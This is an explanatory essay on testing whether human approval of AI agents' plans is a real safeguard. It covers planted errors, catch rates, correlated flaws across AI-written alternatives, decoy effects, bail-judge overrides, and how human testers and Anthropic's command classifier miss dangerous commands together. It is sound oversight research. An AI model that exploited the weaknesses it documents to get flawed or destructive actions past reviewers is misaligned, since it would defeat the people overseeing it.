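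The post was promoting Claude Code's automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic chose the commands and the environment, though the vendor recorded the decisions. Even allowing generously for possible bias, 13.6% is so low that it is hard to see people as a strong barrier when they click through dozens of one-line prompts. The result is much weaker evidence about a developer who reads a plan for her own shop before any work starts.

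### Puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes a cleaner version of the test that uses reasoning puzzles, and it reports how people treated right answers as well as wrong ones. Its three experiments included 1,372 people in total. Each person tried seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

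People could ask a chatbot next to the puzzle for help. Hidden instructions, chosen at random, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification either way. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the third, some earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they were right. The table shows the shares of answers that people rejected and the d′ calculated from them.

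| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| 3, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 3, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

With 30 seconds per puzzle, people rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how selective people were, but nothing in the time-pressure row suggests that these people could tell good advice from bad.

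With pay and feedback, people rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and followed more of the right ones, so they became more discerning, not just more suspicious. They still accepted almost 58% of the wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, since the same people got both. Approvers rarely learn whether the plans they approved were any good, and a company that plants errors and reveals them afterwards would give them some of that feedback.

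The rejection rates have two weaknesses as a guide to approvals. First, they cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, a little over half, and people who were sure of their own answer probably didn't ask, whereas an approver gets a recommendation every time. Second, many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer on their own, so some of those who "followed" it weren't misled.

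Accuracy across all the puzzles avoids both problems. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points, although people were free to ignore them. People with a chatbot were also more confident than those without one (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence didn't fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose, so asking approvers how sure they are would have been a poor substitute for planting errors.

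People who rejected a wrong answer didn't always find the right one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. So about a quarter of the rejections led to another wrong answer, much as a developer might reject a flawed plan B and pick a plan A that is also flawed.

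Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the study used structured tasks and was "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" more than a description of everyday AI use. The effect could well be larger or smaller for a professional who knows the subject. The effect of pay and feedback seems more likely to carry over, since both gave people a reason to check the AI's answers.

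### Flawed plans that people could edit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied a situation closer to the developer's. Its 248 online participants worked with an assistant that drafted a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and about half could edit the plans first.

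Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit trusted each flawed plan. Averaged over the tasks, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and the same share of the sound ones, so their d′ was zero.

That average is a little unfair to the participants. The researchers rated a plan for paying off a credit card as flawed, but it led to the right result in more than 70% of runs when nobody edited it, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The clearest case of misplaced trust is a currency task with two transactions, one to buy euros and one to sell dollars. The plan put both into a single step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, as the participants' tutorial had explained, so it always dropped one. The unedited plan failed every time, and 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

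Letting people edit helped a little with that plan. On a five-point scale, its quality rose from 2.0 to about 2.4, and its success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited the three sound plans, and all three got worse on average. The success rate of one of them, which set some alarms, fell from around 92% to around 79%. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so they were engaged, but their edits often made the plans worse.

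Testers should therefore count the sound plans that approvers damage as well as the flawed ones they repair. The study is less informative about current agents because it used GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than the ones developers use in 2026. A stronger model would leave fewer flaws of this kind, but the remaining ones might be harder to see.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests ways to make people examine AI-written plans more carefully, for instance by prompting them about a plan's assumptions. One measure is how many people change their rating of a plan's readiness after the prompt. This is useful for showing that people reconsidered, but they can also change their minds about a sound plan. The researchers also score the accuracy of people's feedback, which is closer to a catch rate.

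Some errors show up only across a series of recommendations. Each recommendation to hire one candidate over another can look reasonable, even when the advice favours the same group in forty cases out of fifty. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. To find out whether approvers notice this kind of error, testers would have to plant a whole series of biased recommendations and count complaints about the pattern as well as refusals.

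### A child-welfare score that went wrong by accident

In some jobs, planting errors would be indefensible. It would be wrong, for example, to lower a child's risk score on purpose to see whether anyone noticed. A software fault caused similar errors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how the staff responded.

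Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, calculated from public records. The highest-risk cases also carried a flag that made investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores.

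Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations suggested that the workers were right, since more than half of the families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest.

The evidence on wrong flags is weaker. Workers sent 57% of the cases flagged by mistake for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.2.

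The same researchers qualified this result in a longer analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They counted only 41 cases with a mistaken flag, far too few to establish a nine-point difference. Once they adjusted for the type of allegation and the worker, staff seemed, if anything, to lean towards following the mistaken flags. Overruling a flag required a supervisor's approval, so it took effort, as changing a profile did for the Polish counsellors.

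The errors also weren't random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict from the rest of a family's file how wrong its score would be. The cases with scores that were too low may simply have sounded more alarming on the phone. The comparison still shows that the workers didn't follow the score blindly, but not that they noticed it was wrong.

Allegheny's workers may have paid the score little attention in the first place. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If Allegheny's workers did the same, a score of 13 would not have affected their decisions, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't ignore the tool altogether, though. The county investigated 58% of the cases that qualified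 for a flag before it introduced the tool, and 71% afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff coped as well as they did because they had the call itself, could look up the correct records, and in many cases had learned the job before the score was introduced. The shop's developer may have only the agent's description of plan B, so her catch rate could be much lower than the staff's even if she is just as careful.

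### How many errors to plant

An approver who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%. If she also rejected 2 of 40 matched plans without errors, her d′, which measures how well she tells flawed plans from sound ones, would be 2.5, with an interval from about 1.6 to 3.4. That is enough to show that she isn't rubber-stamping these errors, but the intervals are too wide to show much more.

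Someone who catches every planted error could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 divided by the number of errors, at 95% confidence. If she catches 60 out of 60, her true miss rate could still be 5%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, she would have to catch about 300 in a row.

Few approvers will ever see that many planted errors. If a developer reviews 10 plans a day and testers plant an error in 2% of them, she sees about one a week. Reaching 60 would take 300 working days, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model behind the agent. Measuring a separate catch rate for each of the four flaws in the earlier table would take four times as long.

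The practical solution is to pool results across approvers. If 50 developers see 4 planted errors each and catch 160 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval for the team's catch rate runs from about 74% to 85%, or somewhat wider because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Four errors are too few to judge any one developer, so the company shouldn't discipline someone for missing two of them. If it did, developers would soon learn to reject more recommendations, including correct ones.

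### Rare errors and airport X-rays

Planting errors more often would shorten the wait but change what the testers are measuring, because people are better at finding things that turn up often. If 0.1% of an agent's recommendations are dangerously wrong and testers plant errors in another 2%, the approver sees about twenty times as many wrong recommendations as she would in normal work.

Airports test screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software displays a message that the threat was fake. Airports calculate her catch rate from the fake threats and estimate her false alarm rate from the harmless bags she stops. Screeners get practice and immediate feedback, and they see far more weapons than passengers bring.

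The projected images test only the person at the screen. In 2015, American news reports revealed that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. A good score on fake images evidently doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works, just as a developer's catch rate doesn't show that the shop's other database protections work.

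In a 2005 laboratory study, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggested that when tools were rare, people mostly became more willing to answer "nothing there" (a higher threshold, in signal detection theory) and not much worse at telling a tool from clutter (little change in d′).

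Raising the threshold is sensible up to a point, because when errors are rare most refusals are mistakes. An approver who wants to keep total costs down should turn down a plan only if what she sees is at least this many times likelier in a flawed plan than in a sound one:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where *p* is the share of plans that are wrong. Suppose a missed flaw costs as much as 100 needless refusals. At the natural rate of 0.1%, the ratio is about 10, so she needs fairly strong evidence before she refuses. With the planted errors added, *p* is 2.1% and the ratio falls to about 0.5, so even a weak suspicion is enough.

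This makes a large difference for an approver with a d′ of 2.5. At the natural rate she would catch about 62% of wrong plans and turn down 1.5% of good ones. During the test she would catch about 94% and turn down 17%. The testers would measure 94% and might promise it to their customers, but after the test she would go back to missing more than a third of the wrong plans. Real approvers don't do this calculation, but the volunteers who missed rare tools shifted in the same direction.

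The experiment with the dangerous commands was well designed in this respect. Each tester had seen no other planted command beforehand, so the test itself hadn't taught them to expect danger. For the same reason, the drop from 17% to 5% may also have an explanation other than fatigue. After 50 harmless prompts, even a tester who isn't tired has good reason to think the next one is harmless too.

Large companies can plant errors at close to the natural rate and pool the results. If 200 developers each answer 50 prompts a day, planting errors in 0.1% of prompts gives about 10 planted errors a day and 60 in a week or so. Companies with fewer approvers could plant errors at two or three higher rates, each in a different group, and see how steeply the catch rate falls as errors become rarer.

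Another possibility is to plant errors permanently, as airports do. The approver's threshold for rejecting a plan then stays low all the time, so the measured catch rate is closer to the share of real errors she catches. The drawback is that she will keep rejecting sound plans, up to one in six in the example above.

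## Whether the alternatives give the approver a real choice

Planted errors show how well an approver judges the plans in front of her, but she can only do as well as those plans allow. Suppose the shop keeps its phone customers in a separate table, and the agent overlooks that table when it reads the code. Plans A, B and C then all leave the phone customers behind. However carefully the developer compares the plans, she will lose those customers unless she turns down all three.

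A company needs to measure the options as well as the approver. It can check how much the plans differ in their expected consequences and how often they share a flaw. It can also check whether the approver can reject all the plans, edit one or ask for others, and whether the approver ever does.

### How far the plans differ

Suppose testers estimate what each plan would cost two kinds of shop, counting lost sales, database fees and slow service.

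| | Plan A | Plan B (recommended) | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop that closes at night | $100 | $400 | $900 |
| Shop that sells round the clock | $2,000 | $400 | $900 |

An owner who closes at night saves $300 by picking A instead of the recommended plan, while an owner who never closes saves nothing. If the agent serves equal numbers of both, being able to choose is worth at most $150 per decision on average. If the agent instead offers three versions of plan B that copy 500, 1,000 or 2,000 records at a time, and their costs differ by at most $20, the screen still shows three plans but nobody can gain more than $20 by choosing well.

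These estimates will be rough. Someone who knows the shop should make them without relying on the agent, because an agent that overlooked the phone customers would leave those customers out of its estimates too.

Having software compare the wording takes less effort, but it can mislead. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used software to compare answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. It converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored pairs for similarity, with scores near 1 for answers that mean nearly the same. It sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

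Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison lacked a proper baseline. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. So plans A and C could score as similar mostly because both describe moving the same database. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection weakens the finding but doesn't refute it.

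A better method is to sort the answers by idea and count. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. They summarise such counts as an effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where *p* is the share of answers that use each idea. If the developer's agent drafted 100 plans for the same job, and 80 copied in batches, 10 closed the shop and 10 wrote to both databases, the effective number would be about 1.9. Three equally common approaches would give 3. The measure treats every idea as equally worth having, so it complements the cost estimates and can't replace them.

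### How often the plans share a flaw

Suppose each of three plans is flawed 10% of the time. If the flaws are independent, all three plans are flawed 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If every flaw comes from one shared cause, such as a misreading of the code, all three are flawed together 10% of the time. In an intermediate case, a misreading spoils all three plans in 5% of jobs, and each plan goes wrong on its own in about 5.3% of the rest, so each is still flawed 10% of the time overall.

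| Source of the flaws | All three plans flawed | When the recommended plan is flawed, at least one other is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.1% | 99% |
| About half from one cause | 5% | 50% |
| All from one cause | 10% | 0% |

An approver might spot every flaw and always pick a sound plan if there is one, but never refuse a whole set. Over 1,000 jobs she would let through 1 flawed plan if the flaws were independent, 50 if half had a common cause, and 100 if all did. Someone who always took the recommended plan would let through 100 in all three cases, so her skill would prevent 99 flawed plans if the flaws were independent and none if they all had a common cause.

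A coding agent's plans may share a flaw because the agent often reads the code once and then writes all its plans from that reading. To check, testers can collect cases where the recommended plan was flawed and count how often the other plans had the same flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for pairs of models. It divides the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. Two plans that are each flawed 10% of the time would score at most about 5% if their flaws were independent, and 100% if every flaw were shared.

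Language models share mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. Random picking understates how much agreement to expect, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Even so, when models share a mistake, an approver will have trouble finding an alternative without it.

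Asking many models doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a long list of alternatives can contain a sound one without helping the approver find it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. But if the questions had four options each, 15 models guessing at random would include the right answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure doesn't show that a good judge could have picked it out.

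Programs are closer to plans than quiz answers are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the share rose to 72% on unusual inputs such as extreme values. Taking the majority result of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain expected from independent failures, and only 27% when one model had written all three. Telling the models to be unconventional made almost no difference. Many of these models were small or already dated, and the study left out problems that were too easy, so current agents may fail less often, though not necessarily more independently.

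Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 programs that newer systems, coding agents from several companies, had written to one specification. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. One mistake explained much of the overlap. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points.

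Ron and colleagues were repeating a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 people separately wrote the same program and their failures also overlapped. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. A shop that got one of its three plans from another company's agent would probably gain some protection, though much less than you would expect from the 0.1% figure.

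### Weak alternatives that help the recommended plan

Even when a set contains a sound alternative, the other options can steer people away from it. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) demonstrated this with 153 business students. In one question, a beer cost $1.80 and had a quality score of 50, and another cost $2.60 and scored 70. A third cost $3.00 and also scored 70, so it was clearly worse than the $2.60 beer but not clearly worse than the $1.80 one. The third beer is a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar but better one look good.

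Hardly anyone picked the decoys, but across six kinds of product they raised the share of people choosing the similar but better option by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Most theories of choice rule this out because they assume that adding an option can only take choices away from the others. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because some of them repeated their earlier answers.

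An agent could produce the same effect without anyone intending it. If it has two good plans, A and B, but must offer three, it may add a slower version of B. The extra plan makes B look better next to A, whether or not B is marked as recommended.

Researchers dispute how far the decoy effect extends beyond the laboratory. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) ran 19 studies with realistic options, such as drinks to taste and photographs of hotel rooms, and found no decoy effect in any of them. Some decoys seemed to backfire. Adding a watered-down grape drink cut the share of people choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%. In a choice between gambles, a decoy raised the share choosing the riskier one from 14% to 28% when the odds appeared as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they appeared as a shaded wheel.

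Other studies give more support to the decoy effect. In *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects*, people chose the option the decoy was meant to favour 64.8% of the time with the decoy and 53.8% without it, although the effect appeared in only three of the four tasks. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found a similar bias in British wine purchases, though it was far weaker among frequent wine buyers. *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its experiments, the effect was proportional to how well the manipulated feature predicted a good outcome, so people may use a decoy as a clue only when such clues tend to help.

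The effect is most likely when an agent gives approvers numerical scores for each plan's cost and risk, and less likely when they must read paragraphs. Testers can check for it by removing the weak plan for a random half of the approvers and keeping the recommended mark the same for everyone, either on B or absent. Suppose B gets 75% of choices when the weak plan is there and 60% when it isn't. If people's preferences were fixed, removing an option could not lower B's share, so the 15-point fall means that the weak plan was raising it. Testers would need roughly 400 approvers in each half to detect a fall of 9 points, the average in the original experiment.

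Replacing the weak plan with a strong one, written by an experienced engineer, tests instead whether the agent's list left out something owners wanted. Some fall in B's share is expected, because the new plan is real competition. If many owners move to the engineer's plan and the cost estimates indicate that it suits them better, the list did leave something out.

### Rejecting the whole set

Huber and colleagues told their students to choose one of the beers, and the prompt "which plan?" is nearly the same instruction. A developer who dislikes B may pick whichever plan is next to it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who didn't choose the AI's answer were more likely to pick a particular alternative if the screen showed it beside that answer. They did so at similar rates whether the researchers had selected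 the alternative at random or as the person's most likely answer.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, but refusing one plan is easier than refusing three, because a list suggests that at least one of its items is acceptable. No one seems to have measured how often people reject a whole set of AI-written plans.

Testers should first check whether the screen lets the approver reject every plan, edit one, type her own answer or ask for more plans, and count the clicks each option takes. They should also check whether rejecting every plan ends the job, since she may accept a poor plan to avoid starting again. They can then use logs to count how often people use each option. But an approver who has never rejected a whole set of plans may have seen only good ones.

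To settle this, testers can plant the same flaw in every plan, taking the same precautions as for any planted error. The flaw could be the overlooked phone customers or any mistake that several real agents have made. Each approver sees one of three sets, chosen at random, and the results might look like this.

| Set shown | Picked B | Picked A or C | Rejected the set or fixed the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
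| All plans sound | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Flaw in B only | 30% | 62% | 8% |
| Same flaw in all three | 66% | 19% | 15% |

When only B has the flaw, B loses 50 points, so at least half of these developers react to it. Only 15% refuse or repair the set when every plan has the flaw, compared with 2% for the sound set. A company that tested only flaws in single plans would badly overestimate its protection against a misreading that affects every plan.

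The developers in the last row may be reluctant to refuse, or they may not have noticed the flaw. When only B omits the phone customers, a developer can spot the omission by comparing B with A and C. When all three omit them, she has to remember the phone customers herself. Testers can separate these explanations by showing the uniformly flawed set to two more groups. One group also sees a list of every table in the shop's database, which serves as a reminder. The other gets a "none of these" button as prominent as the plans. If the list raises rejections, people lacked information. If the button raises rejections of the flawed set but not of sound sets, the original screen was discouraging people from refusing.

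Testers should also look at what the agent offers after a rejection. If the developer clicks "reject" without giving a reason, the agent may write three new plans based on the same misreading. Comparing those plans with the ones it writes after a reason such as "you forgot the phone customers" would show how much a rejection achieves on its own.

### When only one approach is good

Plans may be similar because the task has one good solution. A competent engineer might also propose copying in batches every time, and an agent that invented two alternatives to satisfy a variety rule would at best waste the developer's time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked four models to solve 80 mathematics problems, either once or by several strategies. Asking for several strategies slightly raised one model's score, slightly lowered another's, and lowered Claude's more substantially, even though a problem counted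 as solved if any one strategy worked.

The objection can't explain the shared errors, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. It also doesn't explain all the similarity among right answers. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) tested people and three recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) on puzzles that each had several correct solutions. The models' choices were significantly less varied than people's. The puzzles were small and the people were American volunteers from an online panel, so the gap may differ for database moves.

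A company can test whether the task explains the narrow range of plans by asking a few engineers to write plans for the same kind of job without seeing the agent's. If all their plans also copy data in batches, the narrow range probably comes from the task. If two of the engineers suggest an approach that the agent never offers, and it is estimated to cost less for some shops, the agent is leaving out options that owners could use.

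When there is only one good approach, the agent should present one plan and ask whether to go ahead. The developer then can't choose between plans, but she can still catch an error, and she may find it easier to refuse when asked a yes-or-no question than when shown three versions of the same plan.

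## What the approver changes in the outcome

A real check improves outcomes, and careful reading doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the shop's developer studies plan B for an hour and refuses it. Her refusal doesn't improve the outcome if B was sound, if the plan that runs instead has the same flaw, or if an automatic test would have stopped B the next morning anyway.

Two measures detect these failures. Override accuracy is the share of an approver's refusals in which the recommendation was wrong and its replacement was better. An added catch is a wrong recommendation that the approver stops and no other safeguard would have stopped.

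### How often refusals are right

In the 200 decisions described earlier, the approver refused 23 recommendations, 8 of which were wrong, so her override accuracy was 35%. Those 8 refusals each added a correct decision and the other 15 each lost one, so she made 153 correct decisions to the AI's 160. When each decision has only two possible answers, an approver does better than the AI only if more than half of her refusals are right.

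Approvers can improve outcomes even if most of their refusals are wrong, because a needless refusal usually does less harm than a missed flaw. If a missed flaw does 20 times as much harm, refusals reduce total harm as long as more than 1 in 21 is right.

Override accuracy also depends on how good the agent is. Suppose an approver refuses 80% of wrong plans and 5% of sound ones. If 10% of plans are wrong, then out of every 1,000 plans she refuses 80 wrong ones and 45 sound ones, an override accuracy of 64%. If a better agent gets only 1% wrong, she refuses 8 wrong plans and about 50 sound ones, and her override accuracy falls to 14%, although she judges plans as well as before. The fair comparison is with someone who refuses at random, whose override accuracy equals the share of plans that are wrong (10% in the first case and 1% in the second).

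### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Economists have measured how accurate bail judges are when they overrule an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where an algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or get arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judges often overruled it. By law, they are supposed to consider only that risk, so the researchers could classify each decision as right or wrong. That is harder to do when a shop owner weighs a night of closure against two weeks of fees.

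Counting right and wrong overrides is still difficult, because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. An approver has the same problem, since a refused plan never runs. The researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and that some judges release far more people than others. From how misconduct changes between strict and lenient judges, they estimated what it would be if everyone below a given risk score were released. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge who differed from the algorithm only in being more lenient would score the same.

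On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the worse ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so no one could have told the two groups apart from a log of overrides. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release. A developer who refuses every database plan for a week after a colleague's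 migration goes wrong would make a similar mistake.

The result comes from one city and rests on an extrapolation, although several extrapolation methods gave similar answers. The finding about override rates is probably the most useful to a company, which might otherwise reward the staff who override most often.

Pressure to agree doesn't improve outcomes either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and went back to normal soon after, but misconduct barely changed.

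### AI alone, person alone and both together

Over the 200 decisions, the approver scored higher with the AI than alone, but the AI alone scored higher still. Comparing only her scores with and without the AI would make the arrangement look like a success. The relevant comparison for an approval step is with the agent's recommended plan running without her.

The Dane County bail study, in which court staff gave the judge a formula's scores in a random half of cases, allows all three comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the scores made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. To get around the missing outcomes, they relied on the random split, which should put about the same number of people who would behave well if released in each half. Suppose 600 people in one half were released on a signed promise and behaved well, compared with 580 in the other. The judge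 must then have required cash bail needlessly from about 20 more people in the second half, though the study can't identify them.

The formula never decided a case alone, so for that comparison the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results, but it still did worse than the judge. In cases the judge decided without seeing the formula's recommendation, the judge required cash bail 25% of the time and the formula recommended it about 37% of the time. The additional bail it recommended was largely unnecessary. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. The data were interim, and the researchers present the analysis as an illustration of their method.

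The judge in Wisconsin did better than the algorithm, and most judges in the other city did worse. These results are compatible because one study held the algorithm to each judge's own release rate, while the other did not limit how strict the formula could be. The Wisconsin judge may also resemble the skilled 10% of judges in the other city. A broader review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which leaves them little room to help or harm.

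*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of the hundreds of experiments done outside the courts, all published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports differences as *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but somewhat worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

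The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, adding a person made results worse than using the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same setup for different tasks, including two on which the AI was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at deciding when to overrule it. The shop's developer may be better than the AI at judging plans that depend on how her customers behave, and worse at judging plans that depend on thousands of lines of code.

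Those experiments mostly predate chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

In the newer analysis, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and its human authors checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures behind the averages may be wrong. Both analyses also compare the combination with whichever side scored higher in each experiment, sometimes by luck, which makes the loss look a little bigger than it is. A more serious limitation here is that most of the tasks asked people for a final answer, whereas an approver can prevent a single very harmful mistake even if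 they are wrong on average.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis, about 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that AI companies run all three conditions on their own research tasks. They add that a better team score is evidence about oversight only if the person's job was mainly to oversee. If the person and the AI each did half the work, the score doesn't show whether the person caught the AI's mistakes.

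### A person behind an automated check

The same question arises when the other safeguard is software. In the experiment where 1,053 paid testers each encountered one dangerous command, Anthropic also ran the commands through its classifier, the automated check that decides whether Claude Code may go ahead. The published figures are enough to complete a full table.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
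|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, but the classifier would have stopped 137 of those anyway. If a company had people like these review the commands the classifier allows, they would catch 6 of its 116 misses, and the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall from 11.0% to 10.4%. Adding the classifier to human review does far more, since it stops 800 of the 910 dangerous commands the testers approved.

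If the testers' catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of its misses, or about 16. They caught only six, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. Some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous, so the two safeguards tended to fail together, as the plans in the last section did when they came from the same misreading.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers, and reports in the same post that business customers who use the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. The test used the kinds of commands its classifier targets, which are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test.

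The testers also worked without the classifier. Someone who knew that an automated check had already passed a command might look even less closely, or she might look more closely if she saw only a few unusual prompts a day.

The result also doesn't cover errors that the classifier isn't looking for. Plan B's copying step deletes nothing and sends nothing outside the shop, so a classifier of this kind would probably allow it. A developer who noticed the lost address changes would then make an added catch. A company should therefore measure added catches separately for each kind of error and assign people to review for the kinds the software doesn't check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

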